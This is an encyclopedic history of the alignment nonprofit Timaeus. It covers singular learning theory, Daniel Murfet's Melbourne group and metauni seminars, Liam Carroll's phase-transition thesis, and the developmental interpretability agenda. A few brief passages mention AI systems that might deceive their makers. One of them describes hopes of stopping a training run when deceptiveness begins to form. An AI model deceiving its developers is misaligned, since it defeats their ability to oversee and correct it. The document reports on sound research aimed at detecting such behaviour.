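# The founding of Timaeus in 2023 and its roots in Daniel Murfet's Melbourne group

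## Singular learning theory and how Daniel Murfet came to it

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organisation that applied singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend. It announced itself on 22 October 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that in 2026 it merged with Resolution, a larger nonprofit that Timaeus's leaders had founded with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Timaeus had its origin in the University of Melbourne's mathematics department because the theory rests on algebraic geometry and Daniel Murfet, who brought it to alignment, was an algebraic geometer there.

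### Parameters, loss and belief

A neural network turns inputs into predictions using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how badly the predictions at a given parameter setting fit the data. Here it is the average, over data points, of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent, in which they start from one random setting and repeatedly adjust it in a direction that lowers the loss.

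Bayesian learning spreads belief over all parameter settings, starting from a prior distribution. Each new data point raises the weight of the settings that gave it a high probability and lowers the weight of the others. After n data points, the weight of a setting with loss L is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL). The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it, and singular learning theory (SLT) is largely a body of such theorems. Sumio Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, developed SLT over some twenty years with his students and a few collaborators, and set it out in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

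### What makes a model singular

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues follow Watanabe in calling a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different predictions, and a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. Formally, the second condition is that the model's Fisher information matrix is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is singular.

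A model with only two parameters can have a singularity. Suppose a model predicts y = abx, where a and b are its parameters. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give identical predictions, since only the product ab matters. If the true relationship is y = 0, the correct settings are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form two lines crossing at the origin. This crossing is what geometers call a singularity. There, changing either a or b alone leaves the prediction correct, but changing both makes it wrong.

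Neural networks fail the conditions everywhere. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 podcast interview by Filan, Murfet described this kind of symmetry as rather boring. If it were the only kind, it could be treated as a technicality. He finds the theory interesting because different regions of parameter space have different kinds and amounts of freedom, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

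Much of classical statistics assumes that models are regular. One of its central results, asymptotic normality, is that as data accumulate the posterior contracts into a bell curve around the single best parameter. The curve's width comes from inverting the Fisher information matrix. In a singular model that matrix may have no inverse, and the best parameters may form lines, surfaces or crossings like the one above instead of a single point. The theorem therefore does not apply, and neither does the Laplace approximation, a widely used shortcut that replaces the posterior near its peak with a bell curve.

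### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, a number written λ, replaces the bell curve. Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss, near its minimum, rises as a sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀². Every movement away from the minimum raises the loss. In such cases λ is half the number of squares, so here λ = 5. If the last two squares are removed, the loss no longer depends on x₉ or x₁₀, the minimum becomes a two-dimensional plane, and λ = 4. A lower coefficient means more freedom to move without raising the loss, and in the theory, such a solution counts as simpler.

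In general, λ is defined by the volume of parameter space near the solution where the loss is within a small tolerance t of the minimum. As t shrinks, that volume shrinks in proportion to t^λ. If t is ten times smaller, the volume falls by a factor of 100,000 in the ten-square case but only 10,000 in the eight-square case. The steepness of the squares does not affect λ, because multiplying them all by 100 changes the volume by a constant factor but not the exponent. Murfet and colleagues use this to argue against the folklore that "flat" minima generalise well because their curvature is low. In a singular model, the number of directions that matter is more important than how sharply the loss curves along them.

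For neural networks, the loss generally cannot be written as a sum of squares, and 2λ need not be a whole number. Watanabe's formal definition covers these cases. If K(w) is the gap between the model at parameter w and the truth, and φ(w) is the prior, then −λ is the largest pole of the function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. The coefficient is therefore also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), a term from algebraic geometry. Finding the pole requires resolution of singularities, a technique that changes coordinates until a complicated set of crossings takes a simple standard form. Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organisation Resolution owes its name partly to this technique.

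### A transition in numbers

The coefficient matters because it enters Watanabe's formula for how much belief a region of parameter space receives. A rough derivation goes as follows. After n data points, the settings that still count are those whose loss lies within about 1/n of the region's best loss L. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and each carries a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiply the two and take minus the logarithm, and the result is the region's free energy:

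F ≈ nL + λ log n

A region with lower free energy contains more of the posterior. The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

Suppose region A has loss 0.11 and λ = 4, while region B has loss 0.10 and λ = 5. B is more accurate but more complex. It has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds log n, at about n = 650.

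| Data points n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.4 | 33.0 | about 37 to 1 for A |
| 650 | 97.4 | 97.4 | about even |
| 1,000 | 137.6 | 134.5 | about 22 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 250.4 | 238.0 | about 240,000 to 1 for B |

Belief stays in A and then moves to B over a fairly narrow range of n, without drifting gradually through the space between them. This is a Bayesian phase transition. A regular model has only one shrinking bell curve, so nothing like this happens in it. Murfet told Filan that this picture of learning as a series of jumps was the main thing he would want a newcomer to take from the theory.

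The formula is asymptotic. It becomes reliable as n grows large, but it leaves out smaller terms that can matter. If an omitted constant counted against B by 2, the crossing in the example would move from about 650 to about 880. Murfet said that in one small network his group studied, the prior contributed a constant large enough to make a difference at the sample sizes they used. Theory alone therefore could not show that the jumps occur in real systems, and Murfet recalled that as late as 2023 his group doubted it would find them even in toy models.

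The formula also applies only to Bayesian learning. The n in it counts data points, and the derivation doesn't involve gradient descent, which moves a single parameter setting through a series of steps. Murfet thinks it is a reasonable guess that a network in training passes through similar stages, but he told Filan that no rigorous argument supports this.

### From linear logic to scaling laws

Murfet told Filan that he spent decades on algebraic geometry and its links with string theory, then some years on linear logic, a system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he did not leave academia until early 2025. He became interested in deep learning in the years after 2012, through friends and colleagues at UCLA, where he was a postdoctoral researcher. For a while he followed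 it as a spectator.

Two things changed that. The first was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Murfet was struck that its neural network played very well even without searching through future moves. To him, as someone who studied logic, this suggested that much of what people call reasoning might come down to perceiving a problem in the right way.

The second was *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They used roughly fifty years' worth of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of data. In all four domains the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Two different designs for predicting the next word had almost the same exponent, about −0.066. Better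 designs shifted the curve down without making it steeper. To Murfet this looked like the sort of universal phenomenon that mathematicians and physicists care about, where the details of the particular system don't matter.

Murfet has dated the Baidu paper to September 2019 and remembered it as the first on scaling laws in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but it appeared in December 2017 and covered recurrent and convolutional networks. Two papers from September 2019 may explain the mix-up. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), a follow-up to the Baidu paper, used the same power laws to project how much more data and computation future systems would need. *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (Clift, Doryn and colleagues, 2019), which has Murfet among its four authors, extended the Transformer's attention mechanism and found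 the change useful for logical reasoning in reinforcement learning. Murfet may well have read the Baidu paper that month, when it was nearly two years old.

Murfet then returned to Watanabe's book. He had opened it once before and put it away because the claim that algebraic geometry was useful for statistics seemed to him too wild to be true. (His accounts differ on whether this first attempt came before or after the scaling paper.) He had a reason to persist the second time, because he wanted a way into deep learning that used the mathematics he already knew, and Watanabe's theory put his own field at the centre of the subject. Hardly anyone else was studying it, and he could name few people outside Japan who had worked on it at all.

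### The 2020 paper

The first substantial product of this interest was a paper that Murfet and five Melbourne colleagues finished in October 2020. Murfet and Susan Wei contributed equally. The paper introduces the theory and reports a set of small experiments.

Its central argument is that a huge neural network may still be a simple model, which is the "good" of the title. Statisticians often choose between models with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n data points. With a million of each, the penalty is about 6.9 per data point, as much as the loss from guessing at random among a thousand options. By this standard, nobody should use a large network. But the criterion depends on the Laplace approximation, which is invalid for singular models. Watanabe's corrected version replaces d/2 with λ, which can be far smaller.

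A related result is that averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior, gives an expected error of about λ/n on new data. A single best-fitting setting has an error of C/n, and in singular models C is generally larger than λ. To test this, the group took small networks with three inputs, froze the early layers after ordinary training, and sampled from the posterior over the last one or two layers, at most 18 weights. They then measured how fast the error fell with more data. In the deepest network with ReLU units throughout, the estimated constant was 1.98 for the single setting, 1.47 when they sampled the last layer and 0.84 when they sampled the last two. Sampling also did better than the single setting in the other three designs.

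The Laplace approximation did terribly, as predicted, but singularity can hardly be the whole reason. It gave infinite values when applied to two layers, where the model is singular. It still gave constants above 1,000 when applied to the last layer alone, where the group had expected it to be mathematically sound.

The group also tested whether λ depends on what the network has to learn. In a regular model, λ is fixed at d/2. They gave a network with five hidden units and 21 parameters three target functions of increasing complexity, built from three, four and five units. To estimate λ, they sampled from the posterior at several "temperatures", which control how far the samples stray from the best settings, and measured how quickly the loss rose as the temperature rose. The theory predicts a straight line with slope λ. The estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555, compared with 10.5 for a regular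 model of that size.

The increase is in the predicted direction, and a smooth variant of the network gave nearly the same numbers, which helps because the theory strictly requires smoother functions than ReLU. But the increase from three units to four is only about half the reported standard deviation. The experiment also didn't compare its estimates with an exactly known value for these networks, so it supports the claim that λ is far below d/2 much better than it supports any particular value of λ.

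Murfet and his co-authors acknowledged in the paper that nobody had a method for estimating λ in a modern network, and that the relation between gradient descent and the posterior was an open problem. The scaling laws that had drawn Murfet in were also an open problem. In the theory's basic result, error falls as 1/n, an exponent of −1, but the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. Murfet and his co-authors suggested that the difference might come from the theory's usual assumption that some parameter setting matches the truth exactly, which real data do not satisfy.

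### An early doubt

In *Embryology of AI*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Murfet said he came to singular learning theory a few years before he was drawn into thinking about AI safety. He has compared the theory's place in AI to that of thermodynamics in the age of steam, as a chance to understand why the engines worked, with no particular wish to make them run faster.

When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a mathematician with an interest in alignment, asked Murfet how the theory might apply to the problem, Murfet's first answer, as he recalled it to Filan, was "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment". The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician was work on the theory of idealised agents, by people such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, and it seemed far removed from statistical learning. Watanabe himself, however, drew a connection between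 singular learning theory and alignment in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024). He argued that because the role of a parameter in a singular model is not unique, inspecting the parameters cannot settle whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

λ was also hard to calculate in practice. Working it out for a single model took serious algebraic geometry and could occupy a doctoral student. Murfet has said he was "extremely pessimistic" that anyone would ever estimate it for a network with a hundred million parameters.

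## The metauni seminars and Liam Carroll's explanation of the theory

When Murfet was first asked what singular learning theory could do for alignment, he was working through Watanabe's book in Melbourne with a few students. They called themselves the Melbourne Deep Learning Group. They held their weekly seminar inside a computer game, and much of what they wrote in 2021 and 2022 was master's theses.

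### The Melbourne group

Susan Wei, a statistician, co-wrote the 2020 paper with Murfet and colleagues. It was published in a journal in December 2022. Tom Waring finished a thesis in October 2021 on program synthesis, the problem of finding a program that fits given examples. Spencer Wong's May 2022 thesis was on the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's October 2022 study was on structural degeneracy, the ways different weights can compute the same function.

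Edmund Lau explained the theory in a blog, *Probably Singular*. He later went into government work, and in November 2025 the University of Sydney listed him as a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. Zhongtian Chen was first author on the group's 2023 study of phase transitions in a small network. Liam Carroll wrote the thesis on phase transitions that later introduced many alignment researchers to the theory.

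### Seminars in Roblox

Murfet founded metauni, a project that teaches mathematics inside a game, on 11 January 2021. Its members meet in Roblox, an online platform best known for children's games, and organise on the chat service Discord. On its front page, metauni invites anyone to join and quotes the geometer Alexander Grothendieck, who thought that going beyond what is known takes the innocence of a child absorbed in play.

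At a seminar, participants' avatars gather around virtual whiteboards in Roblox while the speaker writes and talks. James Clift, first author of the 2019 Transformer paper that Murfet co-wrote, had working boards ready within three weeks of metauni's founding. Over the following year, volunteers added features that let latecomers see what was already on a board, let anyone replay a talk, and saved the boards' contents between sessions. In January 2022 metauni switched to spatial voice, in which people sound nearer or farther depending on where their avatars stand. Visitors can also copy a key from a board and use it to read that board on the web.

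Murfet was still running the seminar on Watanabe's theory in May 2025. The recordings, titled *singular learning theory* and numbered, begin with "what is learning?" The seventh covers how the free energy behaves as data accumulate, and the ninth regularly parametrised models. Seminars 12 and 13 reach the main theorems. In Watanabe's 2009 book, the first main theorem uses resolution of singularities to put the log likelihood ratio of a singular model into a standard form, and the second derives the free energy formula from that form. The group therefore took about a dozen sessions, mostly of an hour or more, to reach the formula.

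The seminars then moved towards current AI. The later recordings of *singular learning theory* include one on the state of scaling laws in late 2022, one on in-context learning (a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt), one on open problems, and one in which Farrugia-Roberts presented his thesis. Few people watched the recordings, and the one of seminar 12 had 102 plays after two years.

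Other seminars ran alongside this one. Adam Dorr led Disruption, an open discussion of how new technologies displace old ones. Murfet and Ken Chan read Euclid's *Elements*, Rohan Hitchcock taught statistical mechanics to mathematicians, and Tom Burns ran a seminar on how neuroscience could help people understand AI systems.

### Farrugia-Roberts and the alignment literature

The metauni seminar that mattered most for alignment was a weekly AI safety reading group that Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet ran from June 2022 to February 2024. It was also one of the smallest, with three to five people attending. They mostly discussed and criticised technical papers, with some philosophy and ethics. In *AI Safety Reading Group at metauni*, a request for retrospective funding, Farrugia-Roberts wrote that the group had a sizeable effect on his own career and, he thought, on Murfet's. As an applicant he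 had a reason to say this, but Murfet's account agrees with his. Murfet told Filan that of the people around him, Farrugia-Roberts probably cared most about alignment and was the one he talked to most about it.

Murfet already knew an older version of the problem from reading a good deal of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who was writing about the control of intelligent machines by the mid-twentieth century. Murfet thought the problem was serious but not pressing, because AI didn't work. Later he came to believe that AI was going to work, but for some time he didn't connect this with his belief that the problem was serious.

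His reasons for doing mathematics also drew him to the subject. He saw his research as adding a brick to a collective wall, a brick that others might not have laid for decades. Much of the point was gone if a machine would soon be able to do the same for five cents' worth of electricity. He told Filan that the more he believed this would happen, the harder he found it to continue his earlier work.

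### The SLT for Alignment Plan

Murfet set out his first ideas for using the theory in a document called the "SLT for Alignment Plan". In a 2023 funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the future founders of Timaeus called it the first proposal of developmental interpretability and said it came out of metauni. They were listing their achievements for funders, but the claim is plausible because Murfet was discussing both Watanabe's theory and alignment papers at metauni every week.

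According to the application, the plan sketched connections between singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Murfet explained the idea to Filan by analogy with developmental biology, which studies an organism by watching it form in stages. If a network's internal structure also forms in stages, and the theory can detect them, researchers could study each piece of structure as it appears instead of analyzing the finished network all at once.

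Murfet dated these preliminary ideas to the middle of 2023 and considered the proposal quite speculative at the time.

### A phase transition in Carroll's thesis

The plan relied on phase transitions, and Carroll had already produced some for his October 2021 thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, which Murfet and Thomas Quella supervised. His research page, *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, summarises the thesis. He sampled from the Bayesian posterior of very small ReLU networks while gradually changing the "truth", the network that generated the data.

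Carroll took his definitions of phases and phase transitions from physics. A phase is a region of parameter space around a singularity of interest. In a first-order transition, one region replaces another as the one with the lowest free energy, much as steam replaces liquid water at the boiling point. In a second-order transition, a region appears, disappears or merges with another.

His first experiment used a model and a true network, each with two inputs and two hidden units. A hidden unit is active on one side of a line across the square of possible inputs, and its weight vector points towards that side. Carroll started with the true network's two weight vectors pointing in opposite directions and turned both by an angle θ until they coincided at θ = π/2. At that angle, a single unit of double strength can replace both.

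The model can then match the truth either by splitting the work equally between its units or by giving all of it to one and switching the other off. Both solutions are exact, but Carroll counted nine effective parameters for the first and only five for the second. For each value of θ he ran the sampler four times, drew 20,000 samples per run, and looked at where they fell.

At θ = π/2, the two units contribute equally in hardly any of the sampled networks, as the theory predicts. But the change came before that, at θ ≈ 1.26, when the two true vectors were still about 36 degrees apart. No network with a dead unit can match the true function exactly at that angle, yet most of the posterior probability moved to such networks.

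The free energy formula explains why. The learning coefficient λ isn't strictly defined for ReLU networks, but Watanabe proved a bound that uses half the number of effective parameters in its place. That gives 4.5 for two working units and 2.5 for one. Treating the bound as exact gives the simpler solution an advantage of 2 log n. With 1,000 data points, for example, this is about 13.8, so the simpler solution has the lower free energy as long as its loss is worse by less than 0.0138 per data point. As the true vectors turn towards each other, the extra loss from using one unit shrinks, and at some angle it falls below that threshold.

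Carroll inferred the transition from where the samples gathered. He didn't measure the free energies themselves, which are very hard to estimate by sampling. He also thought that his prior, a bell curve centred on zero, had probably favoured the solution with the dead unit. The result held with a flatter prior, but the sampler became unstable. The main limitation is that he varied the true distribution and not the amount of data. The experiment shows belief moving from one kind of solution to another when the task changes, but it doesn't show that this happens as a network learns.

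In a second experiment he used three units whose true weight vectors pointed 120 degrees apart. When the vectors are equally long they sum to zero, so a network with all three reversed can compute the same function if its biases and constant term are adjusted. Carroll then lengthened one true vector, so that the reversed network could no longer match the function exactly. The reversed solution had disappeared from the samples by the time that vector was about twice its original length. He called this second-order transition unsurprising, since he had designed the experiment to produce it. He could not fully explain why belief was stronger in the original orientation even at equal lengths, when both solutions were exact. He suspected that the two have the same λ and differ only in the smaller terms that the free energy formula omits.

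### Distilling Singular Learning Theory

The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave Carroll a grant to work full-time for six weeks on turning the thesis into something more readable. He published the result as a sequence on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, between 16 and 24 June 2023. He timed it for a two-week summit on the theory and alignment, announced for 19 June (Lin, 2023, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*). In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) thanked Murfet as his "supervisor and editor-in-chief" and wrote that the sequence's main long-term goal was to widen the theory's reach and encourage new research. He expected readers to know basic Bayesian statistics and calculus but no algebraic geometry.

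That opening post outlines the argument and separates what Watanabe had proved from what remained speculative, including everything about alignment. The next post, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, introduces singular models and the learning coefficient.

DSLT 2 covers the free energy formula using a one-parameter model whose loss has two valleys. One valley contains the exact answer, and its loss rises as a square, so λ = 1/2. The other is slightly wrong but much flatter, with loss rising as a fourth power, so λ = 1/4. The flatter valley has the lower free energy until about 17 data points, after which the accurate one does.

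In DSLT 3 Carroll classified every way to change the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network without changing its function, provided that the true network is of the same kind and has no more hidden units than the model. Some of these changes, such as swapping two units or rescaling one, are always possible. Others exist only for particular true networks, and the phases in DSLT 4, which presents the thesis experiments, come from these.

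### Objections from readers

One reader thought Carroll's contrast between the classical theory and Watanabe's was "a bit of a strawman". Carroll had written that complexity in regular models depends on the number of parameters. But VC theory, a central part of classical learning theory, measures a class of models by how many different behaviours it can produce, however many parameters it has. The reader granted that VC theory also fails to explain why neural networks do well on new data. Carroll did not reply in the thread. The objection is correct about classical learning theory as a whole, but his narrower comparison still holds, because the Bayesian information criterion and asymptotic normality do rely on the parameter count.

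Another reader asked why the theory needed so much mathematics. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network whose weights take up N bits has 2^N possible settings, and one can count how many of them compute a given function. Suppose gradient descent ends at each setting with probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the loss and β is a constant. The probability of ending with a particular function is then proportional to the number of settings that compute it times e^(−βL). Simple functions are the ones that many settings compute, so this gives a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy without any geometry.

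Carroll left this unanswered in the thread too, though he told someone who had found the theory convoluted that it was deep but had a natural theorem at its core. The counting argument reproduces the basic trade-off, but it assumes that gradient descent samples settings in this way, which Carroll regarded as an open question. It also counts only exact matches, so it gives each function a fixed complexity. In Watanabe's formula, the penalty grows as λ log n, because more data rule out more of the settings that only nearly compute the right function.

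Readers also objected to the title of DSLT 2, "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Carroll answered that almost nobody had heard of the theory at the time, so he chose a title that would catch people's attention and left the details for later. He also argued that a regular model can represent simple functions, such as a polynomial with some zero coefficients, but its posterior does not tend to concentrate on them. When a critic offered a polynomial counterexample to the link between low λ and simplicity, Carroll considered it pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in practice. He admitted that he knew little about the standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes something.

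Carroll was more cautious about gradient descent than about Bayesian learning, where he considered the role of singularities proved. He expected ordinary training to move towards regions of low λ too, but called this "just a postulate for the moment". Leon Lang, who read the whole sequence closely, pointed out a difficulty in the example with two valleys. With enough data the posterior ends up in the more accurate valley, but gradient descent would presumably stay in the other one if it started there. Carroll agreed, and guessed that spaces with very many dimensions behave differently. Lang also suggested that the number of training steps and the number of data points may be closer than they look, because large language models often see each piece of training data only once. Carroll broadly agreed.

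Carroll had planned to end the sequence with a post on what the theory could do for alignment. He dropped it when the outline of the new research programme grew into a separate document, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which he linked to instead.

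## From first contact to the founding and naming of Timaeus

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* had four authors, and Murfet was the only one from Melbourne. The other three, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, came to Watanabe's theory from outside Murfet's group. They contributed most of what was needed to turn the research idea into an organisation.

### A talk in May 2021

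Gietelink Oldenziel spoke publicly about the theory more than two years before Timaeus existed, at an online summit described in Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021). His slides are dated 12 May 2021. Topos, a mathematics institute, wanted AI safety researchers to meet specialists in applied category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the relations between them. Hirsh writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the summit grew out of exchanges between Topos and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and met on six days that May. Participants used Gather, a video-calling service in which they moved avatars around a two-dimensional map, much as metauni's members were doing in Roblox.

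Gietelink Oldenziel began *Singular Information Geometry* (2021) with the Fisher information matrix and its uses in thermodynamics and evolutionary theory. He then showed that one of the smallest possible neural networks, y = a·tanh(bx), is singular wherever ab = 0, and presented Watanabe's result that the error of Bayesian prediction falls as λ/n. His bibliography had two works, one of which was the Melbourne group's paper, then seven months old. He closed by asking whether "compositionality", the study of how large systems are built from parts, could help calculate λ for large networks. He didn't mention alignment in the slides, although many in the audience worked on it.

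Gietelink Oldenziel also wrote to Murfet to ask what the theory could do for alignment. Murfet told Filan that he ignored the first email because he doesn't get to every email. Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. Murfet's first answer was negative, but he later reconsidered, and he credits Gietelink Oldenziel with prompting him to do so.

### Two physicists from Amsterdam

Hoogland was born in Amsterdam, grew up mostly in the United States and returned to the Netherlands to study. He told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in 2026 that he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and thought the problem it described was important but distant. He finished a master's degree in theoretical physics in 2021 and spent a year on a health-technology startup before deciding that he didn't care about it. By then early AI coding assistants had convinced him that there might not be much time.

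Hoogland entered AI alignment through the winter 2022–23 cohort of MATS, which had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* places him in the group of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who studied how AI systems might deceive their makers. Hoogland told Hsu that a future co-founder introduced him to singular learning theory. He didn't say which one, but it was probably Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been giving talks on the theory since 2021. It appealed to Hoogland because its mathematics and even its notation came from statistical physics, where he had an advantage over most people in alignment.

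During the programme Hoogland wrote an explainer, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. The trick is that a network can change its effective number of parameters as it learns. He wrote that he was deeply indebted to Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars, and he thanked Murfet, Edmund Lau and Gietelink Oldenziel for comments. So the Melbourne group was already helping to explain its work to alignment researchers some months before Carroll's own sequence appeared.

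Hoogland expected the objection that the theorems hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and replied that a few trillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train) is much closer to infinity than to zero. This isn't fully convincing, since how much data is enough depends on the size of the terms the formula leaves out. He took three other objections more seriously. The theory's "generalisation error" isn't quite what engineers mean by the term, and the basic theorems assume that a network can match the truth exactly, which no real network can. His biggest doubt was about what Bayesian inference has to do with gradient descent.

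Van Wingerden also had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, which is probably how he and Hoogland knew each other. He had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, and at Timaeus he took charge of operations and finances.

### The Berkeley summit

In April 2023 the organisers invited people to a two-week workshop in Berkeley on singular learning theory and alignment. The first week would cover thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and singular learning theory, and the organisers promised that anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree could follow it. The second week would apply the theory in depth to one example, the "toy models of superposition", which are very small networks that Anthropic researchers had built to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

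The organisers later moved the first week online, and Lin announced that the Topos Institute would stream it. The research talks followed in person. Lin warned that understanding what a network has learned would not solve alignment on its own, but expected any real progress to involve breakthroughs in that understanding.

About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to the founders' application to Manifund, and the organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. Watanabe gave the keynote. Filan took a week off to listen, and the recordings include him asking what he called basic questions. He had first heard of the theory from Hoogland at an effective altruism conference and had politely told him to follow his dreams. By the summer of 2023, it seemed to Filan that everyone was talking about it.

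### The case for developmental interpretability

The four organisers published *Towards Developmental Interpretability* on 12 July 2023 to mark the end of the summit. It built on Murfet's earlier idea of studying a network's structure as it forms. Hoogland later told The Cognitive Revolution that the approach was attractive because, if a model with billions of parameters acquires its structure in far fewer changes, studying those changes makes the problem more manageable.

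One premise of the plan is that sudden changes occur in training. The evidence cited was work on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern by finding an earlier instance of it in the text, and on the chess knowledge that DeepMind's AlphaZero acquired. Another premise is that different networks go through similar transitions, so that what researchers learn from one applies to others. The comparison offered was with anatomy, which is possible because every mouse has the same organs in the same arrangement.

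They also claimed that transitions are easy to find, which is the weakest part of the argument. They relied on two signs of second-order transitions in physics: some measurable quantities diverge, and large-scale order appears. But the jumps the free energy formula describes are first-order. Three months later the founders themselves wrote that transitions might not be visible to "naive probes".

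The most important premise is the working hypothesis that networks learn enough during transitions, though not everything, for transitions to be a useful way of organising the study of networks.

To connect this with Watanabe's theory, they also had to conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in his sense. They admitted that this was unclear. Physicists speak of phase transitions in large collections of particles, while a training run is more like the path of a single particle. They expected a connection because the shape of the loss landscape governs both the path of gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. That makes some relationship likely, but it doesn't imply that a jump in one accompanies a jump in the other. They had checked the details only in the toy models of superposition.

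If the conjecture holds, alignment researchers could detect a structural change during training, trace it to a subset of the weights and examine that subset with other tools. In the best case, they could stop a training run when a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness began to form.

The authors' more ambitious hope came from logic, Murfet's old subject. In one simple model of computation, a program can be identified with the record of how it was built from basic parts by fixed rules. They wondered whether the history of a network's transitions might be a similar record, from which one could work out the program the network runs. Researchers in Melbourne had done some preliminary work in this direction on other singular models, including Tom Waring in his thesis.

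The authors listed four findings that would count against the programme:

- Transitions are too infrequent, and most of the important structure forms gradually.
- They are too frequent, and nobody can tell which ones matter.
- They are too large, each involving most of the network, so that researchers have to interpret the whole thing again every time.
- They are too isolated, and understanding each one doesn't add up to an understanding of the final model.

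They had some evidence against the third. Other researchers had found that networks can learn well even when training changes them only within a very small subspace of their parameters, which suggests that changes can be local. For the rest, they proposed six months of "sanity checks", collecting examples of transitions and analysing them with existing tools. They then planned to develop better tools.

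John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had also spoken at the 2021 summit, thought they had undersold their case. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so observers can predict where it is heading. Those predictions fail at a transition, which makes transitions the most important moments to detect, whether or not most structure forms in them. This is a better argument for safety than theirs because it answers the "too infrequent" objection, but it assumes that the dangerous changes are among the sudden ones.

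Another reader asked whether researchers could anticipate a transition. Murfet replied that, in the group's limited experience, the learning coefficient showed a transition under way earlier than training and test performance did. He didn't know whether this would be early enough to detect a structure as it started to form.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on idealised agents had been Murfet's model of what alignment research looked like, later reviewed the post and called the programme one of the most interesting in the field. But she doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. She thought the theory's potential to explain why networks generalise was important enough on its own, since alignment depends on a system behaving well in situations it did not meet in training. She also saw gaps in the theory, which did not cover gradient descent or any other tractable learning algorithm and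 did not explain what makes neural networks special among singular models.

### Six months of funding

The four then asked for money on Manifund to carry out the sanity checks. They planned to finish their analysis of the toy models of superposition and do the same for induction heads. They would also use the loss, the learning coefficient and other measures to look for transitions in a range of other models with known internal structure. At each transition they would work out which weights were involved, reverse-engineer what had formed, and compare it with the structure in the finished network. They expected to write up the results as papers.

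The application makes more confident claims than the agenda. The stated purpose was to find out whether the programme was viable, but the applicants also expected to have enough evidence within six months "to confirm" that it was. They predicted concrete new alignment techniques within two years. They described measurements in some detail but did not say what result would make them give up.

They were vaguer about the possible harm. Like other work on understanding networks, theirs might help companies build more capable AI. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year, were less sure about the longer term, and declined to describe how it could happen. The budget included a fellowship for a confidential assessment of the risk.

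They had no other funding when they applied. In its October announcement, Timaeus put the grant at $142,000 and named Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch as the main people behind it. The grant page lists $144,650. The difference could come from small donations made after the founders wrote the announcement, or from rounding of an earlier total.

### The announcement

The founders announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023. Its mission was to make "fundamental breakthroughs in technical AI alignment using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences". The founders were focusing on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability "for now" and expected to broaden the research later. They also wanted to bring established scientists into alignment, where they thought senior researchers were in short supply. They hoped to pilot a course at the University of Melbourne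 in late 2024.

Timaeus had no central office. Its members worked remotely and met online in seminars and on Discord, and in person at workshops. Murfet was research director, Hoogland executive director, and Gietelink Oldenziel, by then a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. As fiscal sponsor, Ashgro received and administered the money on the group's behalf. The founders said they could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

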